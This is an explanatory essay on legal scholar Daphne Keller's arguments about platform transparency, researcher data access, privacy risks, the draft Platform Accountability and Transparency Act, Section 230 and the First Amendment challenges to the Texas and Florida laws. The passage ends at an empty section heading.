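# Daphne Keller on platform transparency, researcher data access and the First Amendment

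## Keller's case for platform transparency up to April 2022

Daphne Keller is a legal scholar at Stanford who studies how large internet platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search govern what people say on them. She argues that the law should make these companies disclose more about how they do this. She also thinks a badly drafted disclosure law could hurt the users it is meant to help, and much of her writing on the subject covers how to avoid that.

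Keller's interest in the details comes from her work at Google, which she joined in 2004 as a product counsel, a lawyer who clears new features before launch. She rose to associate general counsel. According to Stanford Law School's profile *Daphne Keller*, she had primary responsibility for the company's search products and advised on individual decisions to take content down. In a 2021 interview with Sam Kolitch, *The Gatekeepers to Online Discourse*, she recalled a Turkish politician who said that a news report accusing him of self-dealing was false and defamatory. Google could not tell whether he was right or whether the report was important journalism.

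Keller left Google in 2015 and moved to Stanford, where she worked on intermediary liability, the law governing platforms' responsibility for their users' speech. By September 2020 she was directing a new Program on Platform Regulation there, and the Charles Koch Foundation announced in *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible* (2020) that it was supporting her research with a grant. She told the US Senate in the *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2022) that she had also worked on transparency reporting at Google and later advised smaller platforms, including Pinterest, on theirs. She therefore describes the burdens of disclosure from first-hand experience, though she gained that experience on the companies' side.

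### How outsiders learn about moderation

Content moderation is when a platform removes, demotes, labels or promotes what its users post. Platforms do some of this to comply with the law, such as when they take down material after a copyright holder sends a notice. They do the rest under their own rules, which often forbid speech that the law allows.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, with exceptions that include federal crimes and copyright. It also protects them when they remove lawful speech they do not want. Congress hoped to encourage moderation and to spare young companies ruinous lawsuits. But because content rules are private companies' own, courts generally do not review how platforms apply them, and the public learns little from litigation. Keller told Kolitch that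 this lack of information was why nobody could settle the complaint that platforms suppress conservatives. People on every side had anecdotes, she said, but "nobody has a data-driven claim".

Outsiders have three main routes to better evidence. One is the transparency report, a published set of aggregate figures on moderation, such as numbers of removals and appeals. It shows the scale of the work and what the platform believes it did. Readers cannot tell whether any decision was correct, because they never see the post. Comparing companies is also hard, since some count the notices they receive and others count the items listed in them.

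Germany's Network Enforcement Law, which made large platforms report on complaints about illegal posts, shows how misleading the totals can be. For the second half of 2018, YouTube reported complaints about more than 250,000 items, while Facebook reported complaints about 1,048 items. Keller and Leerssen (2020) wrote in *Facts and Where to Find Them* that Facebook's total was probably lower because its complaint form was harder to find. The German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting.

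Vetted researcher access gives approved researchers platform data that the public cannot see, which might include removed posts or activity in closed groups, and they can check the company's own account against it. But somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher and which projects deserve the data, and that gatekeeper may have its own policy preferences. In early 2022 such access was largely a proposal, contained in a US Senate draft called the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) and in the EU's pending Digital Services Act (DSA).

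Scraping is the automated collection of data from publicly visible web pages. No panel has to approve a scraping project, so journalists can use the method as readily as professors. Keller credits scraping and public archives with some of the most important platform research to date. But scraping collects only what is on the page, so it misses private messages and posts that have already been removed. Platforms can also withdraw the tools that make public posts easy to study. Meta has since closed one of them, CrowdTangle, and X has raised its fees for data access, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship*.

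### What the 2020 chapter could and could not establish

Keller wrote *Facts and Where to Find Them* with Paddy Leerssen, then a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam. The paper surveys what outsiders had learned about takedowns from sources ranging from official reports to leaked training manuals. Its most reliable figures are on copyright takedowns.

The best study they found was by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, who in 2016 examined notices sent to Google. Over six months Google's web search received more than 108 million removal requests. The researchers judged 28 percent of them legally questionable. About 4.2 percent, or 4.5 million requests, looked like mistakes because the material had nothing to do with the sender's claim. One automated notice, sent for the musician Usher, targeted a film of Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*.

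Users almost never contested removals. The Motion Picture Association of America reported eight counter-notices for the 25,235,151 web addresses its members had flagged. Keller and Leerssen infer that wrongful removals mostly go unchallenged. That seems right given the error rates, although those rates depend on researchers' own judgments in legal grey areas. Critics attacked the 2016 study for relying on such judgments, and Keller was among those who defended it.

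That kind of study depends on seeing the disputed material, which Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices at Harvard, made possible. According to Lumen, Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 as Chilling Effects. Platforms and senders contribute notices voluntarily. At the time of the chapter, the archive held about 9.3 million notices covering roughly 3.35 billion web addresses. By mid-2025, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*, it held about 43 million notices and almost 10 billion addresses.

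The Lumen archive is valuable because a page often stays online after Google removes it from search results, so a researcher can read the notice, open the page and judge whether the complaint had merit. The law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen's exact copies to discover that many people had forged court orders to get pages removed from Google's results. Dates and stamp numbers on the documents revealed the forgeries. An aggregate report would have recorded those removals as compliance with court orders, or not recorded them at all.

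Lumen provides little information about the moderation that most people argue about. Most of its notices come from Google and concern copyright. When Facebook deletes a post, no public copy remains. A similar archive of deleted posts would have to keep allegedly illegal material after someone had asked for its removal, and it might also break promises to users who had shared their posts privately.

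Some researchers got around the problem with experiments. In the early 2000s, one team posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, and then submitted false infringement claims. Most of the companies tested in such trials complied. These tests can detect over-removal, but they cannot show how common it is across a platform or whom it affects. Keller and Leerssen concluded that the question of bias against particular groups was "all but impossible to truly answer" without representative data on individual removals.

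### The transparency budget

In March 2021, when legislators in Washington and Brussels were ready to act on platform transparency, Keller published a blog post titled *Some Humility About Transparency*. "I don't really know what 'transparency' I'm asking for," she wrote, and she doubted that many other people knew either. Apart from specialists in narrow subjects such as political advertising, almost nobody who campaigned for disclosure had a clear list of what they wanted. This mattered because platforms might never disclose anything the new laws left out.

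Keller allowed that some version of a rule making platforms record everything and sort out later what is useful might suit the very largest companies. She noted the irony, however, of ordering Facebook to stockpile data after years of criticism for doing so. For all other platforms, she proposed thinking in terms of a transparency "budget". Lawmakers can demand only so much disclosure before the burdens outweigh the benefits, so they should prioritize information that people will use.

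In her view, part of the burden falls on users. A platform that must classify and explain every removal has a reason to adopt simpler rules, which will forbid too much or too little. A news site or retailer may decide that a comments section is no longer worth the trouble. A mid-sized platform may sell itself to an incumbent that already has the reporting tools. And if the law prescribes the categories in detail, platforms may adopt increasingly similar rules and features, leaving people with fewer kinds of places to talk.

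Keller gave no figures for the size of these effects and said that it would help to have some. The mechanism is at least plausible. TSPA, the professional association for moderation workers, says in its guidance that each edition of a report can take several months of effort across departments, and that this competes with the moderation team's main job. Keller contributed to the guidance, so it is not independent support, and it deals more with the effort of reporting than with the harms to speech that she predicts will result.

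Her own priorities, which she called "very preliminary", began with the numbers of removals, appeals and successful appeals. Even these counts get complicated in practice, and she had compiled a long list of operational questions about them. She wanted different standards of precision for different facts. For government orders, she wanted exact figures on how many a platform received, how it responded and whether a court later reviewed them. She favored some leeway for a smaller company that modestly miscounts removals under its own terms of service. She also argued that rules should fit platforms that work in different ways, and that lawmakers should be slow to change the requirements once a company has rebuilt its tools to comply.

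The last item on her list is access for independent researchers to the content that platforms removed. Keller wrote that aggregate figures show the public only what platforms themselves think is going on. Researchers have to see the removed content to find mistakes or bias. This item follows directly from the experience with Lumen and is probably the most valuable on the list, but it also puts users' privacy most at risk.

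### Privacy and four kinds of data

Keller took up that risk on 6 April 2022, in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Debate until then had mostly been about who should get platform data and how they should handle it, but she asked what the data would include. It was unclear whether "user data" covered the text of posts, and some readers trusted that "anonymized" data was safe while others did not. She divided the data into four kinds, each of which raised different problems.

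The most familiar privacy problem is content that discloses private information. Researchers can't count posts about vaccine hesitancy without reading posts, and a parent's post about vaccines may describe a real child's illness. Removing the parent's name does not make the illness less private. Deleted posts are a harder problem. Researchers want them because some propagandists post and delete on purpose, and because nobody can replicate a study once its data have changed. But giving researchers those posts would take away ordinary users' power to retract what they said.

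Privately shared content can have public consequences, as when falsehoods in chat apps contributed to violence against Muslims in India. Few people would let researchers read one-to-one messages, but Keller asked whether a Facebook group of 5,000 people deserves the same protection as an email, and whether it matters that thousands of private messages contain the same public link. Similar questions have been debated in surveillance law for years. It is unclear how far the answers apply to researchers, who are not police but might go to them with evidence of a crime.

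A bare count of removals is safer for users' privacy than data about individuals, but aggregate data become riskier when they break users down by age, place or income. Keller cited the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87 percent of US residents. Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) used 1990 census summaries to estimate that 216 million of 248 million people were likely to be unique on those three facts. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63 percent. Both figures measure uniqueness, and naming the person behind a unique record requires matching it to a second list. Sweeney did this when she found the Massachusetts governor's health records in supposedly anonymous data.

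A publisher can leave out small groups, such as ZIP codes with fewer than ten users, or merge them into larger ones. Researchers then can't study those groups separately, and a reader who has the overall total can sometimes recover a missing number by subtraction.

Differential privacy, a more refined method, adds random noise to the figures so that they stay accurate for large groups but reveal little about any one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For a simple count, the usual technique adds noise with an average size of 1/ε.

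Keller's example was a large data set, sorted by national origin, that contains just five Hungarians. If ε is 0.2, the noise shifts each count by five on average. That changes a count of 50,000 Germans by about 0.01 percent, but the five Hungarians might be reported as none or as eleven, which makes any conclusion about Hungarians worthless. Weaker noise would make the conclusion usable but expose the five people. The publisher still has to choose how much privacy to give up for accuracy, and the tradeoff is worst for minorities, whose treatment researchers often most want to study.

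Data that track behaviour over time pose the greatest privacy risk, because a long enough record can identify a person even without a name. In 2006 AOL released 20 million search queries with random numbers in place of user names. Reporters soon identified one woman by comparing her searches with public records such as property sales.

Netflix published movie ratings in the same spirit, and Keller wrote that researchers could identify people in the set 99 percent of the time using modest outside information from public sources. Her claim goes somewhat further than the original study. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. They tried real public profiles from only a few dozen users of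 the film site IMDb and matched two. They called this a proof of concept and declined to estimate how many people an attacker could find that way.

Newer work has made Keller's worry more pressing. AOL and Netflix had released structured records, while free-form posts were somewhat safer because tracing an author took an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web search the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 226 of them, and 90 percent of the names they offered were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All 338 had publicly linked their real identities to their accounts, so people who try to hide should be harder to identify. Still, removing names from posts before giving them to researchers now protects users much less than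 it did when Keller wrote.

Keller declined to say how to balance research against privacy. She thought research sometimes mattered more and sometimes did not, and that neither she nor many others knew enough to settle the question in general. Few of the pending bills tried to settle it, and most left the choice of data to regulators or future codes of conduct. She feared that lawmakers who found the privacy questions too hard would give up on public access and open the data only to approved academics. That would shut out the journalists and civil society groups behind some of the best work on disinformation, and it would not help create another Lumen.

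## The May 2022 Senate testimony and the draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

Four weeks after that post, on 4 May 2022, Keller testified at a US Senate hearing on platform transparency. The chair was Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who had co-sponsored the PATA draft. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Platform Transparency* (2022), the other four witnesses were Nathaniel Persily, a law professor who co-directed the Stanford center where Keller worked; Brandon Silverman, a co-founder of CrowdTangle; Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank; and Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University's business school. Keller's written statement is dated 5 May, the day after the hearing.

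Coons had announced the draft in December 2021 with Rob Portman, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, noted that the bill seemed to draw on an earlier proposal by Persily, who was one of the witnesses assessing the bill.

### How the draft would have worked

Under the draft, a university researcher who wanted platform data would first apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. *Independent Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology's comparison of pending bills, describes the process. The NSF would decide whether the project qualified and which data it needed. The platform would have to be able to feasibly provide the data, and the request would have to be proportionate to the project and not unduly burden the company.

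The NSF would then pass the application to a new office in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. That office would notify the platform and set privacy and security safeguards, such as encryption or a secure room that the data could not leave. The platform could comment on the safeguards before the office made its final decision.

The platform would also have a say before publication. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons, researchers would have to send their finished work to the platform and the FTC, which would check it for personal information and trade secrets. If the platform objected, the researchers could revise, the FTC office would rule on the revisions, and either side could appeal to a federal court. A platform that withheld data would face court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and could lose the protection of Section 230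 in some lawsuits.

Other parts of the draft did not depend on NSF approval. The FTC would have to write rules on the disclosure of advertisements, widely shared posts, moderation decisions and algorithms. Journalists and researchers would get a safe harbor from lawsuits and prosecution if they scraped a platform, set up research accounts or collected data that users donated. To qualify, they would have to work on matters of public concern, protect users' privacy and avoid straining the platform.

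The safe harbor had a sizable gap, because a platform could still block researchers by technical means, including closing their accounts. Persily (2022), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, said the safe harbor responded to Facebook's treatment of the Ad Observatory at New York University. Researchers there had given volunteers a browser plug-in that recorded the ads Facebook showed them, and Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Under the draft as Coons's office described it, Facebook could still have disabled those accounts.

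### Keller's qualified support

Keller wanted the United States to pass a law of this kind. She told the senators that an imperfect first law might be better than none, and that American rules should broadly match the EU's where the two legal systems allowed it. But most of her statement was about problems, and she hoped the drafters would take her comments as "an act of support and an effort to make things better".

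In her spoken remarks, Keller listed mandatory disclosures like those in PATA among the tools that the law should enable. When she posted the remarks on the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's website, she added a note that she had meant only *some* of PATA's disclosures and perhaps should have stressed this more.

Keller was most worried about three features of the various bills before Congress: penalties through Section 230, weaker protection from state surveillance, and rules that suited Facebook or Google but would also bind much smaller companies. She also warned that platforms might challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment.

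Keller wanted an expert agency to write the detailed rules. She argued that nobody knows in advance exactly which data will prove useful, and that this will change with technology and people's habits. But she thought Congress should make the main policy choices, such as how to balance research against privacy. It could set firm limits, such as a minimum platform size, or list the factors the agency must weigh.

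The PATA draft left much for the agencies to decide. For example, it let the FTC decide whether platforms should report on public posts that users had since deleted. In April Keller had only described that tradeoff, but she now leaned toward letting users keep control of their deleted posts.

Harper (2022), in *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure*, made a harsher version of the complaint. He found no limit on the subjects the NSF could approve, so a future administration could favor research into gun owners' social ties or LGBTQ political organizing. He expected the Supreme Court to become stricter about such open-ended grants of power. Even if it doesn't, his practical worry is reasonable. The DSA limits vetted researcher access to the study of systemic risks, and a similar limit in PATA would have partly addressed that worry.

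### Surveillance

Keller was less willing to compromise on government surveillance. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the state, usually by requiring a warrant, and the Stored Communications Act limits when a platform may hand over its users' messages. She wanted any transparency law to say clearly that it did not weaken these protections. She also wanted data given to researchers to stay as protected as it was on the platform, and she did not want a law meant to support public research to create new duties to disclose data to the government itself.

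Keller did not think anyone in Congress intended to expand surveillance, but it could happen by accident. Suppose the NSF approves a study of drug sales in private Facebook groups, and a researcher reads what looks like a confession. Keller asked whether the researcher can, or should, tell the police. If the researcher does, a federal law requiring Facebook to hand over the conversation has given the police information they might otherwise have needed a warrant to get. Keller noted that a court might then treat the researcher as an agent of the state and exclude the evidence, which could spoil the prosecution.

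Keller argued that lawmakers should consider the problem when they decide what researchers may see and whether an agency may approve studies of individuals or small groups. She did not say what the researcher should do.

Public posts raise a similar difficulty. Anyone can read them, but finding and assembling them takes work, and that work protects people in practice. The Supreme Court has limited police use of GPS trackers for much the same reason, even though anyone may watch a car on a public street. A law that makes platforms deliver public posts already compiled may give the police a monitoring tool.

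The draft set a threshold of 25,000 followers for public reporting on accounts. Keller's Twitter following was approaching that number, and she said the reporting would change what she wrote and stop her from using the site for casual talk with old friends. She thought disclosure was most appropriate for advertisements and for commercial publishers that want attention.

### Access without gatekeepers

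In April, Keller had feared that lawmakers would open data only to approved academics. The draft did reserve access through the NSF for university researchers, which would leave journalists and civil society groups to rely on the public disclosures and scraping. She called reform of the laws that restrict scraping "low-hanging fruit" and thought it would also lower some barriers to competition.

The main legal threat to scrapers was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. According to Persily, researchers still avoided some projects because they feared it, despite recent court decisions in their favor. Even Harper, who opposed mandatory disclosure, was willing to amend that law. He preferred this to the draft's safe harbor, which would require judges to decide which research topics were of "public concern". His fix is simpler, but platforms could probably still sue scrapers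 for breaching their terms of service.

Scraping can also harm privacy. Keller imagined a public figure who uses a pseudonym in a Reddit support group for people struggling with infertility. She asked whether a scraper who discovers the person's identity should be free to publish it. Under the draft, FTC guidelines for researchers would have included a rule against publishing identifying information without consent, except about public officials and public figures. That rule would not have protected the person in her example.

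### Section 230 and the "lottery"

When someone sues a platform over a user's post, Section 230 usually lets the court dismiss the case early. Under the draft, a platform would lose that protection if it had failed to provide data for an approved research project and that failure had contributed significantly to the harm in the lawsuit.

Keller opposed any such link between transparency and immunity. Reporting is so intricate that even well-intentioned companies will make mistakes, and she argued that removing immunity for those mistakes would create "a sort of lottery". An error in a report on consumer reviews might let restaurants sue over what their customers wrote, while an error about ranking might bring lawsuits over which news sources a platform should favor. The right to sue would depend on which mistake a company happened to make, without Congress ever having considered whether those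 plaintiffs deserved a remedy.

Platforms would also have to fight frivolous claims for longer, which would encourage them to settle. Keller expected much of the harm to fall on ordinary users, because a platform that fears lawsuits has reason to ban whole areas of controversial speech. Her examples included Craigslist, which closed its personal ads after Congress weakened Section 230 to fight sex trafficking.

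Her argument works best against a law that removes immunity for any reporting error, but PATA's exception was narrower. A restaurant would have had to show that the platform's failure to give researchers data contributed significantly to the harm from a bad review, which is hard to imagine. In *Getting Transparency Right*, published that July, Keller and Levy (2022) conceded that a rule limited to claims related to a specific failing would be "less drastic" but thought it would still produce the lottery.

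They did not discuss PATA's requirement that the failure contribute to the harm. That requirement would probably have defeated most opportunistic lawsuits, although platforms would have had to spend money arguing over it. It would also have defeated most other lawsuits, so the penalty would seldom have had any effect. Keller was probably right that the penalty clause should be removed, but in PATA's case the better reason is that it would have added little to the fines and court orders the FTC already had to enforce the law.

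Keller wanted to protect platforms from lawsuits over disclosures that the law requires them to make. She thought a company that is unsure whether a disclosure is compulsory should be able to ask the agency and rely on the answer. The draft already gave platforms immunity if they followed the FTC's safeguards, and it gave researchers similar protection.

Harper objected that if the FTC's safeguards proved inadequate and a leak hurt users, they could not sue either the platform or the researcher. Keller and Levy later suggested that advocates for affected users should also be able to ask the agency to clarify a platform's duties, which might prevent some harm but would not compensate anyone.

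### Which platforms the law would reach

The draft applied to platforms with at least 25 million monthly US users for most of the past year. In an appendix to her statement, Keller estimated which companies that would include. Eight platforms clearly passed 25 million:

- Facebook, with 262 million users including Canada
- YouTube and TikTok, with more than 100 million each
- Snapchat and Wikipedia, with more than 97 million each
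- Pinterest, with 86 million
- Twitter, with more than 38 million
- LinkedIn, with more than 30 million

Five more probably did. She put WordPress and Reddit above 40 million, Yelp and TripAdvisor above 30 million, and Discord above 25 million.

The law might not have covered all thirteen. CDT reported that the draft applied only to platforms that were subject to FTC jurisdiction and whose primary purpose included delivering ads. Wikipedia was probably exempt because it belongs to a non-profit and carries no ads.

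The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. Keller calculated that the same share of the US population would be about 33 million people. Based on the minimum figures in her appendix, a 33 million threshold would remove LinkedIn, Yelp, TripAdvisor and Discord, leaving nine platforms.

The real change might be smaller, because many of her figures are lower bounds. Her LinkedIn figure dates from 2015, and the site's membership had doubled since then, so LinkedIn would very likely have stayed on the list. For Discord, she assumed that 17 percent of its 150 million worldwide users were in the United States, or 25.5 million. At 22 percent, Discord would reach 33 million. TripAdvisor had perhaps 357 million users worldwide, and a US share of a little over 9 percent would put it above the threshold. A regulator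 might have to settle disputes about how to count users before it could apply the law.

User numbers are also a poor measure of what a company can afford. Keller pointed out that Facebook's reported spending on safety and security, $3.7 billion a year, was almost as much as Snap's entire revenue of $4.1 billion and about nine times Reddit's revenue. Facebook's figure is for 2019 and Snap's is for 2021. The comparison shows that Snap had much less money to spend on compliance than Facebook, even though Snapchat was far above either threshold. It does not show what PATA would have cost any company, because the $3.7 billion covers far more than transparency.

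Some of the data that lawmakers wanted is expensive to produce, such as prevalence, an estimate of the prohibited content that moderators have not found. To calculate it, a company must have people continually review samples of posts in many languages and cultural settings. Such costs encourage blunter rules. Keller and Levy gave the example of a platform that bans all nudity because exceptions for art and medicine would cost more to enforce and report on.

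Keller wanted a platform's duties to depend on the risks of its business as well as its size. She saw a public interest in data about disinformation on political sites, but told the senators that nobody needed a live dashboard of TripAdvisor's most popular hotels. She suggested that agencies "experiment on the giants first" and learn how data collection works at companies like YouTube before writing rules for others.

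This advice could have benefited a company that paid her. Keller disclosed in writing and at the hearing that she consulted for Pinterest, and her written statement said the work included transparency. Pinterest had 86 million US users, so a 33 million threshold would not have helped it, but a rule that started with the largest platforms would have. Persily went further and wanted to limit the duties to the largest platforms, which he named as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter.

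### Whether the law should compel disclosure

Senator Ted Cruz complained at the hearing that Twitter had held down his follower count until Elon Musk announced plans to buy the company. Platformer's *How platform researchers convinced the Senate* attributed the increase to Musk's conservative fans returning to the site in large numbers, but the public had no good way to check either explanation.

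Persily agreed with most of Keller's criticisms and thought that amendments could meet all of them, but he argued more forcefully than she did for compelling platforms to share data. He said platforms had "lost their right to secrecy". He had co-founded Social Science One, a project in which Facebook voluntarily gave data to academics vetted by an outside body. Facebook supplied a large data set on widely shared web links, but it added statistical noise that Persily thought the law did not require. The data also mistakenly left out about a third of the US population, probably including many political moderates. Some researchers had published papers before Facebook corrected the error.

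Persily concluded that companies will always think the drawbacks of sharing data outweigh the benefits until a law pushes them to share. The episode also supports Keller's request that the law tolerate some honest mistakes, since even Facebook made a very large one.

*Testimony of Brandon Silverman* (Silverman, 2022) draws on his experience of watching voluntary disclosure fail from inside Facebook. The company bought CrowdTangle in 2016, and journalists and campaigners used the tool to show which posts were spreading, sometimes embarrassing Facebook. Facebook eventually stopped developing it and broke up its team of more than 50 people.

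Silverman thought the biggest obstacle was that platforms could get away with disclosing nothing. YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and Snapchat offered almost no useful transparency and escaped most of the criticism, so people at Facebook asked whether they should do the same. This is good evidence for a legal duty that covers the big platforms together, because if only one company volunteers data, it alone attracts the bad press. Silverman called PATA "a foundational step in the right direction".

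He also wanted platforms to use industry-wide definitions in their reports, which would make companies easier to compare. This raised Keller's old worry about uniform speech rules, though she and Levy admitted there were good reasons to want comparable figures. Common categories of forbidden speech are riskier than a common method for counting notices and appeals, which seems fairly safe.

Harper opposed forcing platforms to share user data. He regarded a platform's privacy policy as a contract that leaves users with property rights in their data. In his view, a law that sends the data elsewhere overrides users' choice even if the new holder keeps it secure. He compared this to the government putting cameras in people's homes, which would violate privacy even if nobody misused the footage.

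Keller took seriously a related concern, that users share data with a platform on certain expectations and a disclosure law would pass the data to people who might protect it less well. But she conceded that this kind of consent may be a "legal fiction". Harper's argument is also weaker for disclosures that contain no personal data, such as the number of moderators a company employs.

Harper also objected that revealing how moderation works helps people evade it. He had once run a small website about federal legislation, where users changed their spelling to get past word filters and posted obnoxious material when he was away. He wanted the law to exempt moderation systems entirely.

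Keller agreed that evasion was among the most important problems to solve, but she wanted regulators to weigh it against the benefits of each disclosure. A complete exemption would also rule out the access to removed posts she had wanted since 2021. She said at the hearing that "the platforms are grading their own homework" without such access, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Nate Persily and Daphne Keller Give Testimony on Platform Regulation*.

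## The 2023 paper on the First Amendment and the court rulings that followed

Keller mentioned the First Amendment only briefly in her Senate testimony. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. She called it a major concern for disclosure laws and suggested that Congress's research lawyers examine the issue. She then examined it herself in a 2023 paper for the Journal of Free Speech Law, *Platform Transparency and the First Amendment*, as the Supreme Court prepared to hear challenges to laws from Texas and Florida.

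### What Texas and Florida required

Florida and Texas passed their laws in 2021, after the large platforms suspended Donald Trump. The laws mainly limited when platforms could remove users and posts, but they also contained disclosure rules. According to EFF (2022), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the Florida case, platforms there had to warn users before changing moderation rules and tell users who asked how many people had viewed their posts. They also had to publish their moderation standards. Texas required a published policy on acceptable content and a transparency report twice a year.

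Each law also required a platform to tell each affected user why it removed or restricted a post (the individualized-explanation requirement). Texas users could then appeal to the platform. NetChoice and another trade group for large internet companies sued both states.

Such cases depend heavily on which test the court applies. The states wanted the lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the Zauderer test, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its goods or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a sufficient state interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

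*First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two stricter tests. Other rules about commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Compelled speech outside commerce generally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show that its rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

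In May 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, applied the Zauderer test and allowed the law's general disclosures. The judges reasoned that users give platforms their data in exchange for a service, and that the state may make sure nobody misleads them about the terms. But they found the explanation requirement probably unconstitutional even under this lenient test, because platforms remove millions of posts a day and a company whose explanations were not "thorough" enough could owe millions or even billions of dollars in damages.

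That September, Judge Andrew Oldham (2022) wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion in the Texas case, which reached the opposite conclusion on explanations. The Fifth Circuit also used the Zauderer test but upheld all the Texas disclosure rules. In its view, only a burden on the platforms' speech counted, and a large amount of extra work did not prove one.

Neither result fits easily with *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), which Keller had told senators was the most directly relevant case. Maryland had required websites, including those of newspapers, to publish details about who bought political ads and to keep records for state inspectors. The Fourth Circuit held that this violated the First Amendment. In *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services* (2021), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, quotes the court's objection that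 inspection brings the state into "an unhealthy entanglement with news outlets."

The Fourth Circuit also considered how the rules would affect political speech, and it had an example in Google, which had stopped hosting political ads in Maryland. Still, *McManus* helps newspapers more than it helps Facebook, because newspapers brought the case and the judges declined to say how their reasoning would apply to social media in general.

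### Keller's argument

In the draft of the paper that the Election Law Blog publicized, Keller argued that courts in the Texas and Florida cases had missed the main issue, which was that governments could use transparency laws to quietly change platforms' speech rules. As she had argued before, a platform may simplify its rules to make the required reporting easier. The state then gains some control over what ordinary people can say online, even though it has never openly told anyone what to remove.

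The nudity rule that Keller and Levy had described in 2022 shows how this could happen. A platform that drops its exceptions for art and medicine no longer has to decide which pictures qualify or record those decisions correctly in its reports. A museum then can't post a nude painting, even though no legislator objected to it.

The Texas and Florida laws would have pushed platforms in the opposite direction. They required an explanation whenever a platform took a post down, so a total ban on nudity would have meant sending more notices. The easy way to save money would have been to remove less. On *MC LIVE 9/28*, an episode of the podcast Moderated Content recorded at Stanford in September 2023, Keller pointed out that the two states had wanted platforms to remove less all along. She said that transparency mandates could be constitutional but that these were not.

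Keller also worried that officials would use disclosure rules as a threat. After Twitter banned Trump, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded the company's internal communications about moderation, which Keller described as open retaliation. She said politicians of both parties had done similar things. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who co-hosts the podcast, proposed testing any transparency bill by asking whether it would still be safe if Paxton enforced it. PATA would have given the FTC much of the power to write and enforce its rules, so the bill's supporters have to ask the same question about every future head of that agency.

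Keller thought these burdens on speech were fundamentally different from those in food safety cases. If a law makes a soup company print the salt content on the can, the company may use less salt. That raises no constitutional problem, because the government could have limited the salt directly. But the government generally cannot order a platform to delete lawful photographs or keep lawful insults online. If a disclosure rule leads a platform to do so, the state has indirectly achieved a result that the First Amendment bars it from ordering.

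In *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, Sylvain (2026) sees the effect on companies' behavior as one of the main benefits of disclosure, and compares risk assessments for platforms with environmental impact assessments, which make agencies think about damage before they cause it. The comparison works well for pollution or discrimination, which the state may restrict anyway, but less well for lawful speech, because Keller's objection is that the state should not be influencing platforms' decisions about it.

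Keller criticized the courts for relying only on consumer-disclosure cases and treating speech like any other product. This seems mostly right, although the Eleventh Circuit did worry that huge damages would discourage platforms from moderating. It gave much less thought to the users whose posts would face different rules as a result, or to an attorney general who might want those rules changed.

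Her argument would be stronger with evidence of how often and how much disclosure duties change speech rules. Google's decision in Maryland is a real case, but it concerned paid ads, which a company can stop selling. The nudity example is hypothetical. Almost any regulation affects what a publisher does, so a court would still need a way to decide how much pressure is too much.

### An uncertain doctrine

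Keller concluded that existing First Amendment law did not settle the matter, and that advocates and justices could effectively choose the result they wanted and then find arguments for it. She thought this made the need for better theories urgent, because businesses were increasingly using the First Amendment to fight regulation in general.

On the podcast, she gave the example of state attorneys general who usually side with business but were defending the Texas and Florida laws with arguments that would also help a government force ExxonMobil to disclose information about its operations. A broad win for the platforms would help companies like ExxonMobil resist such demands. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2023), a conservative advocacy group, cited both Keller's paper and comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission about climate disclosures in its Supreme Court brief in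 these cases, so the connection was already before the Court.

Keller also suggested justifying transparency laws on the ground that voters need to know how platforms govern public debate. This describes the laws' purpose much better than consumer protection does, since few people want data on political bias in moderation to help them choose between Facebook and a competitor. Election law offers some support, as the Supreme Court has upheld rules that make political spenders identify themselves so that voters can judge their messages.

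However, in *Herbert v. Lando*, a 1979 libel case, the Supreme Court said that a law could not open the editorial process to official examination just to serve "some general end such as the public interest." The remark was not necessary to the decision, but a platform's lawyers would certainly quote it. Lawmakers who justify a disclosure law by democratic self-government would therefore have to explain more specifically what voters need to know and why less intrusive disclosures would not be enough.

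### Keller's critics and allies

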